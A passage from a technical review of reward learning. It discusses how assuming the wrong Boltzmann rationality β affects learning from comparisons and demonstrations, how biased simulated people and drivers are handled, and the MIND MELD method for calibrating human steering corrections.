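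Assuming too low a β makes the observer learn slowly, which limits the advice to err on the low side. At an assumed β of 0.01, one answer to a comparison with a gap of 1 gives odds of only 1.01 to 1. To reach 3 to 1, the observer needs about 110 more right answers than wrong ones, which takes some 220 questions if the person errs one time in four. If the assumed β is exactly 0, no number of questions is enough. Regret in these simulations only partly reflects this slowness, because the observer always acts on its average reward, even when that average barely favors one option. The slowness would fully affect a system that has to decide when it knows enough to act.

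### Whether the asymmetry holds in other simulations

The harm from overestimating β depends partly on the rule that every reward has unit length. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the length of the reward but doesn't fix it, so a wrong β amounts to a rescaled reward. If the true β is 1 and the observer assumes 5, a reward one fifth as long explains the behaviour exactly and has the same optimal actions. Underestimating β, however, can cause problems. If the true β is 5 and the observer assumes 1, the matching reward is five times as long and may exceed the limit. Even when it fits within the limit, the person's behaviour looks suboptimal by the observer's standard, and this shortfall grows with the square of the mismatch.

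*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested the effect of assuming a wrong β in QVIRL, a method of learning from demonstrations that also lets the size of the reward vary. The researchers chose four values of β that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal. They simulated a demonstrator with each value and trained QVIRL on each demonstrator four times, assuming a different one of the four values each time. This gave 16 pairings: four with the correct β, six with one too high and six with one too low. The researchers repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations.

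With little data, the program did best when it was set to underestimate the demonstrator's rationality. Overall, a slight underestimate also seemed better than an overestimate, which agrees with Ghosal and colleagues' result even without unit-length rewards.

This result is weaker evidence than it appears because the study measured the difference between the probabilities that the demonstrator and the program give to the best action, rather than regret. A program that always ranks the best action first can do badly on this measure if it gives that action a lower probability than the demonstrator does. The researchers also averaged the signed differences, so positive and negative errors can cancel out.

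*MAVRL* tests a larger overestimate. It simulates comparisons with a true β of 0.01 while the program assumes 5, and demonstrations with a true β of 0.1 while the program assumes 10. It scores learned behaviour from 0 (random) to 100 (near-optimal). With comparisons alone, the scores on three grids fell from 59 to 47, from 80 to 20 and from 78 to 43. With a single demonstration, they fell from 80 to 15, from 95 to 10 and from 47 to 43.

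The wrong β explains only part of these losses. The simulated people in the baseline had a β of 5 or 10, so the later data were also far noisier, and one nearly random demonstration would teach little even to an observer who knew the true β. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have needed a run with noisy data and the correct β, as Ghosal and colleagues had with the oracle in their experiments.

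The same test shows that other feedback can limit the damage. When the program also had demonstrations, ratings and stops, the noisy comparisons lowered its scores by only about 10 points on the two grids where it had scored 100. Noisy demonstrations still lowered those scores to 38 and 50.

Jeon and colleagues had studied a related mistake in 2020. If a person can choose which type of feedback to give, her choice is itself informative, and the observer needs a separate coefficient for how well she chooses. Regret was high when the observer assumed that people chose the type carefully and they did not. But the true coefficient did not always give the lowest regret, so an oracle's score is not strictly the best an observer can achieve.

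Despite such results, many methods still assume the right value of β is known. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a known temperature, the inverse of β, and calls this a common convention. It leaves the effect of a wrong value to future work and suggests calibration as one way to set the temperature.

### Which type of feedback to ask for

So far β has affected only how the observer interprets an answer. When the observer can choose its questions, β also affects what it asks. Ghosal and colleagues let it pick the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the amount by which the answer should reduce its uncertainty on average:

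$$\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\theta\mid c,x)\,\|\,P(\theta)\big)\right].$$

Here *x* is a question, *c* is a possible answer and θ is a candidate reward. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the answer would change the observer's beliefs. Measured in bits, it equals one bit when the observer learns for certain which of two equally likely rewards is true.

Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are the most informative type of feedback only when the person is reliable, even though a person giving a demonstration picks one behaviour out of all those possible. Even when a person has the same β for every type of feedback, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations if that β is low, and less informative if it is high.

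To see why, suppose there are 20 tiles: one red, one blue, one green, one yellow and 16 grey. One of the four non-grey tiles is worth 1 point to the person, and the other 19 tiles are worth nothing to her. The observer doesn't know which tile she wants. It can ask her to take any tile, as a minimal demonstration, or to choose between the red and blue tiles.

| β for both types | Gain from a demonstration, in bits | Gain from a comparison, in bits |
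|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.0009 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 0.47 |

A person with a β of 5 nearly always takes her favourite tile, which tells the observer which of four rewards is the true one. The comparison is useless if she wants green or yellow, so it can never yield more than half a bit here. At a β of 0.1 she usually takes a grey tile, and the observer learns almost nothing. The comparison removes the grey tiles from her options, so even a noisy answer gives some information about her reward. The free choice and the comparison are equally informative at a β of about 1.8.

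The β at which the better type of feedback switches between demonstrations and comparisons depends on the task. Ghosal and colleagues built a toy example in which the switch came sharply at a β of around 1. They point out that if the unknown reward varies in only one respect, comparisons are always better in that example, because the observer can't ask about the wrong thing. Demonstrations are favoured when rewards could differ in more respects, and comparisons when there are more uninformative options. This counts against the common rule of thumb in reward learning of starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons, since a noisy person's first demonstrations may be the least informative thing to ask for.

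People will usually have a different β for each type of feedback, which makes the choice of question more important. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person with a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, while the default was 1 for all three. To test whether a wrong β does more harm in choosing questions or in interpreting answers, they ran four versions of the observer, one for each combination of true and default values in those two steps.

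Using the true values of β to choose questions greatly affected the quality of the learned reward. In the tile example, a comparison at a β of 10 yields about 0.5 bits, well over a thousand times as much as a demonstration at a β of 0.1. Once the observer asks for comparisons, interpreting them with a default β of 1 underestimates β, so the mistake is fairly harmless.

The order of importance changed in another test, where the default β was too high for every type of feedback. The person's β was 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops, but the observer assumed 10 for all three. It still asked mostly for demonstrations, her most reliable type, so the wrong β did little harm to its choice of questions. But it treated her answers as far more reliable than they were, so the correct β mattered more for interpreting them. When comparisons were the most reliable type and the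 default was again too high for all three, the observer needed the correct values both to choose questions and to interpret the answers.

Ghosal and colleagues note that their simulations leave out the time and mental effort that each type of question demands. A demonstration may take a person much longer than a comparison, so an observer that maximised information per minute could choose comparisons at a higher β than the crossover suggests. To find the β at which to switch, it would have to measure the person's speed as well as her β.

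## Simulated people with systematic biases, including simulated drivers

The simulated people so far made exactly the kind of errors that the observer's formula describes. A Boltzmann-rational person knows the true long-run value of every action and then chooses noisily. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that this requires perfect estimates of those values, which people with limited foresight don't have. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who misjudge the values, to test whether a measured β still helps when no value of β describes the person correctly.

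### Short-sightedness, attention to extremes, and optimism

The biases come from Chan and colleagues. The simulated person values each action with an altered Bellman equation, then applies the Boltzmann formula, with a β of 1, to these distorted values.

A short-sighted person discounts later rewards too steeply. With a discount factor of 0.5 per step instead of 0.99, she values a reward of 10 five steps away at about 0.3 instead of 9.5.

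A person who attends to extremes judges an experience by its most intense moment. Her value for a situation is

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max\big(r(s,a),\;(1-\alpha)\,r(s,a)+\alpha V(s')\big)\big].$$

At α = 1, the simulated driver cares only about the best single moment of a drive. She prefers a drive that scores 5, 0 and 0 to one that scores 3, 3 and 3, although the second has the higher total. At α = 0, she considers only the next reward.

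An optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes:

$$\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\;\propto\;P(s'\mid s,a)\,\exp\big(\tau\,(r(s,a)+\gamma V(s'))\big).$$

Suppose a shortcut has a 10% chance of being clear, and taking it earns 1 point if it is clear and nothing otherwise. With τ = 3, the simulated person puts the chance that it is clear at 69%. A negative τ makes her pessimistic.

The default observer again assumed a β of 1, which would have been right without the bias. The oracle was now given the exact bias as well as β.

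### Where a fitted β helped

With demonstrations, fitting β lowered regret for short-sighted people and for those who attend to extremes. For optimists and pessimists, the fitted and default observers had similarly high regret, which rose as τ moved away from 0. Even where fitting helped, the oracle often had much lower regret.

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated a person with both of the biases that fitting had helped with, setting the discount and α to 0.5. Regret was 0.37 ± 0.12 for the default observer, 0.11 ± 0.08 for the fitted observer and 0.05 ± 0.10 for the oracle, where the ranges are standard errors over ten random rewards and two random seeds. Going by the averages, calibration removed about four fifths of the avoidable regret. If the runs were independent, the gap of 0.26 between default and fitted would be a little under two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.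 The gap of 0.06 between fitted and oracle is smaller than the standard error of either.

The benefit also depended on the feedback type. For short-sighted people who compared two drives, fitting β helped substantially, but only in the narrower range of discounts where even the oracle could recover the reward. For emergency stops, the improvement was slight and not statistically significant. Ghosal and colleagues add that a bias about what will happen next should not affect comparisons, because the person is judging two finished drives and has nothing to predict. An optimist who plans badly may still pick the better of two recordings, so changing the type of question looks more promising for her than changing β.

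Much of the benefit came from lowering β. When Ghosal and colleagues reduced the default from 1 to 0.5, it did nearly as well with short-sighted demonstrators as the fitted value, and when they raised it to 5, it did even worse than at 1. A cautious guess would therefore have provided part of the benefit of calibration. Horter and colleagues propose adjusting β for biased comparisons, which they describe as weighting each observation by how faithfully it should reflect the true reward.

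### Why a stable β and a close fit are not enough

To explain these results, Ghosal and colleagues removed the effect of limited data by using a biased person's exact choice probabilities. For every candidate reward, they computed these probabilities and found the β that brought the Boltzmann formula closest to them, to see whether β stayed the same across rewards. Then they fixed the true reward and measured how well each of the other candidates could explain the person's behaviour.

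For optimists, β varied a good deal between rewards. For example, suppose the alternative to the shortcut is a safe road worth 0.5. The shortcut is worth 0.1, but the optimist values it at 0.69 and takes it 55% of the time. Because she picks the worse road more often than not, the best-fitting non-negative β is 0. Under a reward that doesn't depend on luck, her optimism has no effect and her β is 1. Calibrating on one of these rewards gives the wrong β for the other.

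The Boltzmann formula can also fit the person's behaviour badly whatever the reward. When τ was 40 or −40, none of the candidate rewards came close to explaining it.

For short-sighted people, β was nearly constant across rewards, and some candidates fitted their behaviour well. But when the discount was 0.1, so that almost nothing beyond the next step counted, the fitted observer did worse than the oracle. The candidates all fitted about equally well, so the observer could not identify the true one.

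For example, suppose a person prefers red tiles to blue ones by 1 point and repeatedly chooses between two roads. In one choice out of ten, the next tile is red on one road and blue on the other. In the rest, the coloured tiles are further away, and she is too short-sighted to take them into account. With a β of 1, she takes the red road 73% of the time when the coloured tiles are next to her and 50% of the time otherwise, or 52% overall.

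Calibration gives her a β of about 0.09, whether the researcher assigns her a preference for red or blue. The formula fits her choices closely because it predicts something near a coin toss, and her choices mostly look like one, but it fits nearly as well under the opposite reward. An observer using this β needs about 260 choices, on average, to reach odds of 3 to 1 that she prefers red. An oracle that knows to look only at the choices between adjacent tiles needs about 24.

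The results for attention to extremes followed the same pattern. The fitted observer matched the oracle at bias strengths where some candidate rewards fit much better than others, and did worse where they all fit about equally well. β was stable throughout, but the fitted observer did worse than the oracle where β was most stable. Getting the same β from several assigned rewards therefore doesn't show that this β will recover an unknown reward. It would be more informative to check whether the assigned reward explains the calibration answers better than other rewards do.

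More data would eventually settle the example with the two roads, but it does not help when the bias makes a wrong reward fit best. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyses a demonstrator whose behaviour matches a reward slightly different from her own. The learned reward then contains an error that more demonstrations cannot remove.

### Simulated drivers

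Ghosal and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in a car simulator. A car drives along a three-lane road among other vehicles, and the unknown reward assigns a value to crashing and to each lane. The drivers were all programs, some short-sighted and others that attended to extremes. Fitting β improved the learned reward for both kinds, as it had on the grid. They report no optimistic driver, so the experiment leaves out the bias that calibration had failed to handle.

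A short-sighted driver of this sort might stay in her favourite lane until it is too late to avoid a slow vehicle. An observer who assumes that she plans well will conclude that she hardly minds crashing, and assuming a low β only makes the observer less sure of that conclusion. Only an observer who knows that she is short-sighted can interpret her late swerve as a sign that she wants to avoid crashing.

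In 2021, Chan and colleagues had also used simulated drivers to measure how much such knowledge helps. In their merging scenario, the driver wants to hold a speed of 1.2 while moving into the right lane, where two cars are travelling at 0.8. The observer considers four rewards that differ only in how much the driver cares about her speed, and is given the number of steps ahead she plans. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars under all four rewards. One who plans three or five steps ahead does so only if she cares little about speed; otherwise, she leaves the road to overtake the front car.

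| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the observer assigns to the true reward. The last column converts it back into a probability (a geometric mean). The observer began with a probability of 25% for each of the four possible rewards, so it learned nothing about the reward from the most far-sighted driver.

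A second method, which searches for a single best reward, gave a similar ranking. The learned weights pointed almost exactly in the true direction for the most short-sighted driver (a similarity of 0.999, where 1 is perfect) and well away from it for the most far-sighted (0.350). But Chan and colleagues started this search at the true weights, so the result shows only that the method stayed near them, not that it could have found them from a different starting point.

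In 20 small random environments, they compared perfectly rational people with people whose bias the observer knew exactly. Every bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses made the person more informative than a rational one at some strength, and moderate optimism was the most informative. Calibrating β did not improve inference for the optimists of Ghosal and colleagues. Together, the two results suggest that an optimist's behaviour can contain a lot of information about her reward that a Boltzmann model fails to extract.

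Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as merely noisy does harm, but their Boltzmann observer used a fixed β of 10 instead of estimating it, so their finding is not a case against measuring β. Ghosal and colleagues later showed that a fitted β avoids some of this harm.

In many cases, an observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than the Boltzmann observer. It also did better when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, steep discounting of the future and a fixed limit on how far ahead the person looks. A calibration task that only roughly identified a person's bias could therefore be more useful than a precise estimate of β.

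### Learning a whole way of planning

A more ambitious form of calibration leaves the kind of bias open. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn a person's whole planner, biases included, from tasks with known rewards. Their method has two stages:

1. A neural network receives the layout and the known reward of each calibration task. The program adjusts the network until its output matches what the person does.
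2. The program freezes the network and turns to tasks with unknown rewards. It adjusts a guess at each reward until the network, given that guess, reproduces the person's behaviour.

Shah and colleagues tested their method on simulated people in 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Two of the biases came from hyperbolic discounting, in which a small reward becomes tempting once it is near. A naive person doesn't foresee the temptation and gives in to it, while a sophisticated one takes a detour to avoid it. The other biased people were short-sighted, overconfident that their moves would succeed, or underconfident. Shah and colleagues simulated these five types and an unbiased one, each with and without Boltzmann noise.

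They compared the method with networks trained to imitate a perfect planner or a Boltzmann-rational one, and with a variant that needs no known rewards. The variant starts from a perfect planner, then adjusts the planner and rewards together. They also tried an exact planning algorithm that assumes near-perfect choices. The scores below are percentages of the best possible reward, averaged over the six types.

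| Observer's model of the person | People without noise | People with noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, perfect planner assumed | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, Boltzmann planner assumed | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network, planner learned from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network, planner learned without known rewards | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact algorithm, near-perfect planner assumed | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

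Learning the planner from known rewards gave the best overall score. For noisy people, most of its advantage over the Boltzmann network came from the two hyperbolic discounters, where it scored about 98 or 99 and the Boltzmann network scored 77 and 75. It did worse than the Boltzmann network for noisy overconfident people, scoring 79 against 84.

The exact algorithm beat the learned planner for all six types of people without noise, although it ignored their biases. For an unbiased person, it scored 98.1 and the learned planner scored 86.9. Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural network's errors lowered the score more than learning the bias raised it. But the exact algorithm failed when people were noisy, scoring only 8.7 for someone who was noisy but unbiased. Allowing for noise therefore mattered more in these grids than knowing the bias, which favours measuring β. However, the grids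 made it easier to score well while ignoring biases. Shah explained in a podcast interview with Filan (2020) that the score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward, which many biased people still reach.

The experiment also shows that a model can fit a person's behavior closely while the reward it infers is useless. When Shah and colleagues trained the planner and the rewards together without starting from a perfect planner, the result predicted 72% of an unbiased person's moves on new grids, compared with 62% for the planner learned from known rewards. Yet the rewards learned without that starting point earned 2.6% of the possible reward, close to what a random guess would earn. Nothing in the training had ruled out odd combinations of planner and reward, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem predicts.

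Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more than they did. The paper suggests that the variant without known rewards benefited from initially assuming perfect planning, which was nearly right for most of the simulated people. The method with known rewards had to learn planning from scratch.

The amount of data this calibration needs is a more serious obstacle. The network was trained on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, and the data for each task included what the person would do on every square. By comparison, Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from 20 responses. The method also assumes that a person plans in the same way in every task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably use different rules of thumb in different tasks.

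In the interview, Shah largely accepted the case for the simpler model. A useful model of a person has to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one, and the Boltzmann formula does both. He objected that the formula treats a repeated mistake as a series of independent chance errors.

### Measuring particular biases

Recent work has looked for a model of human bias that is more detailed than a single number but simpler than a whole planner. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines whether it is possible to identify a bias from behaviour at all. Knowing the reward makes this easier but doesn't fully solve the problem.

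Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated drivers who overlook things. In their simple road world, a driver earns 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone and loses 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice carries no penalty but makes the car slip sideways 40% of the time. Each driver decides which objects to attend to by weighing the benefit to her plan against the effort, and a bias can make her more or less likely to attend to a kind of object. A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice crosses a patch where a slip would do little harm but avoids one beside parked cars, while a driver with a strong bias crosses both.

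Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases, recorded 125 drives from each and used the known rewards to estimate the biases. They estimated the tendency to overlook cones more accurately than the tendency to overlook parked cars. A parked car matters so much to the plan that most drivers attend to it whatever their bias, so their driving reveals little about the bias. A calibration task may therefore miss a dangerous habit unless it includes situations where the habit changes the driving. Banerjee and colleagues also applied the method to real road scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, but again with simulated drivers.

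*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) keeps the Boltzmann formula but gives each feature of the reward its own β, so a driver could be reliable about speed but careless about distance. The method uses one set of values for a person's first demonstrations and another for later ones that the robot requests about a particular feature. The researchers tuned the high and low values on simulated feedback rather than calibrating them to individuals.

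Even a correctly identified bias may not stay constant. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let the number of steps a person looks ahead change from moment to moment. They fitted this model to recordings of 52 people in a street-crossing game and 47 in a highway game. It correctly predicted 65% of actions in the first game and 72% in the second, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. The two methods learned consistent rewards, so the new model improved predictions of what people do without changing the account of what they want. If foresight changes from moment to moment, a β or a discount measured in calm traffic may be wrong a few seconds later, when a gap is closing.

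## Human participants in a driving simulator

Ghosal and colleagues used programs as the drivers in their car simulator. They cite MIND MELD as evidence that calibration can work with people in such a simulator. Schrum and colleagues developed that method to teach a simulated car from the steering of human participants.

In MIND MELD, Schrum and colleagues compared each person's steering with the best steering, which they could compute, and recorded how the person characteristically departed from it. They estimated no β and assigned no reward, so the study doesn't test whether people adopt a reward that a researcher gives them. Their results therefore support calibration against best actions directly, and calibration with an assigned reward only in part.

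### Two ways to teach a car to steer

In behavioural cloning, a person drives and a program learns to copy her. The program takes the view from the front of the car and predicts the steering angle she would choose. A good driver rarely has to recover from a mistake, so the program has few examples of how to do it. Once it drifts off her path, it reaches situations it has no examples of, makes worse mistakes and drifts further. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows with the square of the length of the drive, so a drive twice as long can contain four times as many.

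In DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, the car drives itself using what it has learned so far, while the person turns a wheel to show what it should be doing. Her wheel doesn't control the car. The program saves her wheel angles as corrective labels, adds them to those from earlier drives, retrains and drives again. This provides examples of what to do in the situations that the car's own mistakes lead to.

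DAgger learns better than behavioural cloning when its labels are correct, but people struggle to provide correct labels. Schrum's doctoral thesis, *Data-Driven Personalization Techniques to Account for Heterogeneity in Human-Machine Interaction* (2023), describes a comparison by Laskey and colleagues in which the two did about equally well with human teachers. A driver normally turns the wheel, sees the car respond and eases off. Under DAgger the car doesn't respond. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, the 2021 pilot study for MIND MELD, suggests that people who drive often may find this counter-intuitive.

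### Computing the best steering

For calibration, Schrum and colleagues recorded 16 runs of a car heading for a large orange ball among obstacles. Participants believed that a program was driving. In some runs the car reached the ball, and in others it turned left when it should have gone right, or drove straight at an obstacle. Participants turned the wheel throughout to show what the car should have done. The first four runs were practice, so the analysis used the other 12.

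The right answer for each moment came from two standard programs. A path planner called RRT* looked for a short route from the car's current position to the ball, steering clear of the obstacles. A controller then used an approximate model of the car to find the wheel angle that would best follow this route. If $o_t$ is this best angle at moment *t* and $a_t$ is the participant's angle, the correction her label needs is

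$$d_t = o_t - a_t.$$

If the best angle is 90 degrees to the right and she turns 120, the correction is −30 degrees.

The best steering angles can be approximate. Schrum retrained the system on angles shifted away from the best steering by increasing amounts. Its lead over DAgger shrank steadily, but it was still ahead at a shift of 15%. This makes the method easier to use elsewhere, because a rough planner is much easier to build than a perfect one.

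### How the network describes a person's errors

On a new task nobody knows $o_t$, so the program has to predict the correction from the person's steering and from what it learned about her during calibration. Her steering alone is not enough, because identical wheel movements can need different corrections. Suppose a teacher holds the wheel straight until second 3 and then turns it 120 degrees to the right. If she is always on time and accurate, the program should leave her labels alone. If she is usually a second late and turns a third too far, she should have turned the wheel 90 degrees at second 2. Her label at second 2.5 then needs a correction of +90, and her label at second 3.5 needs a correction of −30.

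MIND MELD handles this with a neural network in three parts:

- The encoder takes the wheel angles from a short stretch before and after the moment in question and condenses them into a summary. It needs the later angles because a late turn shows up only afterwards.
- The prediction part combines this summary with a short list of numbers that stands for the person's style of error, which Schrum and colleagues call her personalised embedding. Its output is the predicted correction, in degrees.
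- The recreation part works backwards. From the summary and the predicted correction, it tries to recover the person's style numbers.

The recreation part is there to make the style numbers informative. Without it, the network could find a correction that suits most people and ignore the numbers. In technical terms, training increases the mutual information between the style *w* and the pair formed by the summary *z* and the predicted correction $\hat d$:

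$$I(w;\,z,\hat d)=H(w)-H(w\mid z,\hat d).$$

*H* measures uncertainty, so this is how much less uncertain a driver's style becomes once we see how she steers and how her steering needs correcting. It is too hard to compute exactly, so the program raises a lower bound on it. In practice, the program minimises the sum of two errors: the gap between the recovered and actual style numbers, and the gap between the predicted and true corrections.

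Schrum and colleagues trained all three parts on the calibration runs of 76 people, then froze the network. For each new participant, the program started from the average style of the 76 and adjusted only the style numbers until the predicted corrections matched that participant's calibration runs.

This last step closely resembles estimating β. In both cases, the researcher keeps a model of human error fixed and looks for the value that best explains one person's behaviour on tasks with known answers. To estimate β, the researcher assumes the Boltzmann formula as the model, but in MIND MELD the researcher first learns the model from other people, which is why the method needs 76 participants before it can calibrate anyone.

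### A style of error is not a β

A style records the direction of a person's errors, while β records how costly they are overall. Neither determines the other. To see this, suppose that an error costs the square of its size, measured in tens of degrees, and consider three teachers:

| Teacher's errors | Average error | β from the raw labels | β after subtracting the average error |
|---|---|---|---|
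| Always 30° too far | +30° | 0.056 | infinite |
| 30° too far or 30° short, at random | 0° | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 70° too far or 10° short, at random | +30° | 0.020 | 0.031 |

The teacher who always turns 30 degrees too far has the same β as the one who errs by 30 degrees at random. An observer that had only this β would distrust both equally, although subtracting 30 degrees from the consistent teacher's labels makes them all perfect. The consistent teacher also has the same average error as the teacher in the last row, whose labels remain poor after the same subtraction. An observer that had only the average error would correct both teachers' labels and then trust them equally.

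The last column suggests that the two measurements could be combined. A researcher could use calibration to remove the predictable part of a person's errors and then fit β to the rest. This would answer Shah's objection that the Boltzmann formula treats a repeated mistake as chance, and β would describe only the errors that nobody can correct.

To compute a β, though, the researcher needs a penalty for each error, and the penalties in the table had to be invented. Schrum and colleagues needed none because they measured errors in degrees. When they trained the network, an error of 10 degrees on open ground counted as much as one beside an obstacle. The Boltzmann model, by contrast, predicts that people err mostly where little is at stake. Researchers could test this prediction on recordings like theirs if they assigned a penalty to each wheel angle.

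### Does the network capture how people err?

The 2021 pilot tested the network on 34 people and 12 recorded runs but did not train a car. The network improved the labels by 63% on a run that was not in the training data.

The pilot study also measured style without the network. Dynamic time warping stretches and squeezes one signal until it lines up with another. Comparing a person's steering with the best steering in this way shows how much earlier or later she turned the wheel, and how much too far or too little. The learned style numbers correlated at −.69 with turning too far or too little and at .70 with steering late or early. The signs are arbitrary because the network's scale has no natural direction.

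In the main study, with 118 people, the correlations fell to −.47 and .49, so each of the two tendencies accounts for a little under a quarter of the variation in the style numbers. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the style numbers and the warping measure both come from comparing the same labels with the same best angles. They show that the style numbers have a sensible meaning, but not that a person's style persists from one task to the next.

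Participants differed widely. Schrum's thesis describes one who turned 34 degrees too far on average and was 0.86 seconds late, another who turned 32 degrees too little and was 1.7 seconds late, and a third who turned 127 degrees too far and was a second early. The network shifted and rescaled each one's steering in the appropriate direction. It left the steering of a fourth participant, who was nearly accurate, almost unchanged.

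These differences are hard to predict from what people report about themselves. In the pilot, style was not significantly related to personality or to experience with cars or video games, although it was related to gender. In the larger study, style correlated significantly with video-game experience, but the correlation was only .19. The correlation was also .19 in the pilot, but with 34 people it was not significant. A questionnaire would therefore be a poor substitute for a calibration task.

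### Teaching the car

Schrum and colleagues ran the main test with 42 new participants. After the calibration runs, each participant gave one demonstration of a harder task with more obstacles and turns. Each then taught the car using three methods in random order, with 12 trials allowed for each method: behavioural cloning, DAgger, and DAgger with labels corrected by MIND MELD. The car had a camera image and its own position, speed and acceleration, but not the locations of the ball or the obstacles.

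On the calibration runs, the network improved the labels of the 76 training participants by 55% and those of the 42 new participants by 37.6%. These percentages presumably measure the reduction in the gap to the best angle. The lower figure for new participants is expected, because the researchers had fitted the network to the first group. They could not compute such a figure for the harder task because the best steering was unknown, so the evidence there comes from how well the car drove.

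With MIND MELD, the car reached the ball 2.1 times as often as with DAgger and 2.6 times as often as with behavioural cloning. By the seventh trial with MIND MELD, it had reached the ball at least once for every participant, which never happened with the other methods. After nine trials, the chance that the car had reached the ball three times was above 80% with MIND MELD and below 50% with the others. The car's average final distance from the ball was 20.4 with MIND MELD, 24.8 with DAgger and 28.2 with behavioural cloning.

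These results show that correcting people's labels helps, but not whether the correction has to be fitted to each person. If nearly everyone steers late, a program could shift everybody's labels by the same amount and skip individual calibration. The same question arises with a fitted and a default β. Schrum examined it in her thesis by correcting each participant's labels with the style of another participant, chosen at random, and retraining the car.

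| How the car learned | Mean final distance from the ball |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 28.2 |
| DAgger, with labels as people gave them | 24.8 |
| Labels corrected with someone else's style | 22.2 |
| Labels corrected with the person's own style | 20.4 |

The difference between the last two rows is statistically significant (p = .0016), so calibrating to the individual matters. The car also did worse when the borrowed style was less like the participant's own. But using the wrong person's style still gave 2.6 of the 4.4 points by which MIND MELD beat DAgger, so on these figures roughly three fifths of the benefit required no knowledge of the individual.

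Even this may overstate the value of personal calibration. The natural default is the average style, which is usually closer to a given person's style than a random stranger's is. Correcting everyone's labels with the average style would probably have brought the car closer than 22.2.

Calibration helped some people more than others. MIND MELD's advantage over DAgger was greater for participants who tended to steer later, with a correlation of .36. The two methods performed more similarly for people who gave good labels to begin with.

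Participants also rated MIND MELD as less work to teach than DAgger, although their task was identical in both. The difference remained when Schrum excluded the questions about performance and frustration. How hard people find it to give feedback evidently depends on more than the task, so it doesn't reliably predict how good their feedback will be.

### How far this supports calibrating β

Both forms of calibration assume that a person errs in the target task as she did during calibration. MIND MELD provides evidence for this assumption in humans. What the program learned about a participant from 12 recorded runs made her later teaching more useful on a task that was new to both her and the program. If styles changed from one task to the next, using her own style would have worked no better than using a stranger's.

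The conditions were favourable, however. Calibration and teaching used the same wheel and simulator. The new task was harder than the calibration runs, but Schrum and colleagues describe the two as similar. The pilot's calibration runs had few obstacles and none reached the ball, so for the main study they designed runs that looked more like the later task. The participants were mostly students, with a mean age of about 22. Older or less practised people might make errors that were absent from the network's training data, and the network can only give new participants the kinds of corrections that the original 76 needed.

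Schrum and colleagues also assumed that a person's style stays constant, though they expected it to change over longer use. A driver who corrects her car every day for a month would presumably get better at it, but the program would keep shifting her labels to compensate for a delay she no longer had.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether people can adopt a goal that is not their own, which the assigned-reward method requires. Participants did try to bring the car to a ball that meant nothing to them, so people will evidently pursue a simple goal on request. But the goal was the same in calibration and in teaching, so the experiment could not show whether a person's errors stay the same when she switches from a researcher's goal to her own. Using a β estimated from an assigned reward depends on this. The program also learned how to steer without learning a reward function,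 so the results don't measure regret from a wrongly inferred reward.

### When the right answer is wrong for the person

Calibration against best actions depends on the researcher's idea of what is best. Schrum and colleagues define the best steering as following the shortest route that avoids the obstacles. They acknowledge in the pilot study that this assumes a single best solution, though one passenger may prefer the scenic route and another the fastest.

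Nobody told the participants to take the shortest route. Suppose one of them steers wide around obstacles because she likes to leave plenty of room. The program compares her steering with the planner's, classifies the difference as oversteering, and from then on reduces her turns. As a result, the car passes closer to obstacles than she wants, even though she made no mistake.

There is slight evidence that something like this could have happened, since cars taught with MIND MELD took more direct routes than those taught with DAgger. Schrum interprets this to mean that participants wanted short routes but were bad at demonstrating them, which is plausible for people who have to sit through dozens of trials. She calls this interpretation speculative because the experiment could not distinguish a clumsy wide turn from an intentional one.

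An assigned reward would remove this ambiguity during calibration. The researcher could tell a participant that she loses one point for every metre driven and 100 for a collision, and that nothing else counts. If she accepts this rule, a wide turn is an error by definition. However, the researcher has to trust that participants adopt the rule.

Another project in Schrum's thesis resolves the same ambiguity the other way. Her program, MAVERIC, learns to drive as its passenger does. Its network again represents each person by a few style numbers and uses mutual information to make those numbers informative. MAVERIC predicts the speed, following distance and lane changes that a person would choose on a two-lane highway. Thirty people supplied training data by driving as they would in their own cars, and 24 others tested the result in a simulator that physically moves like a car.

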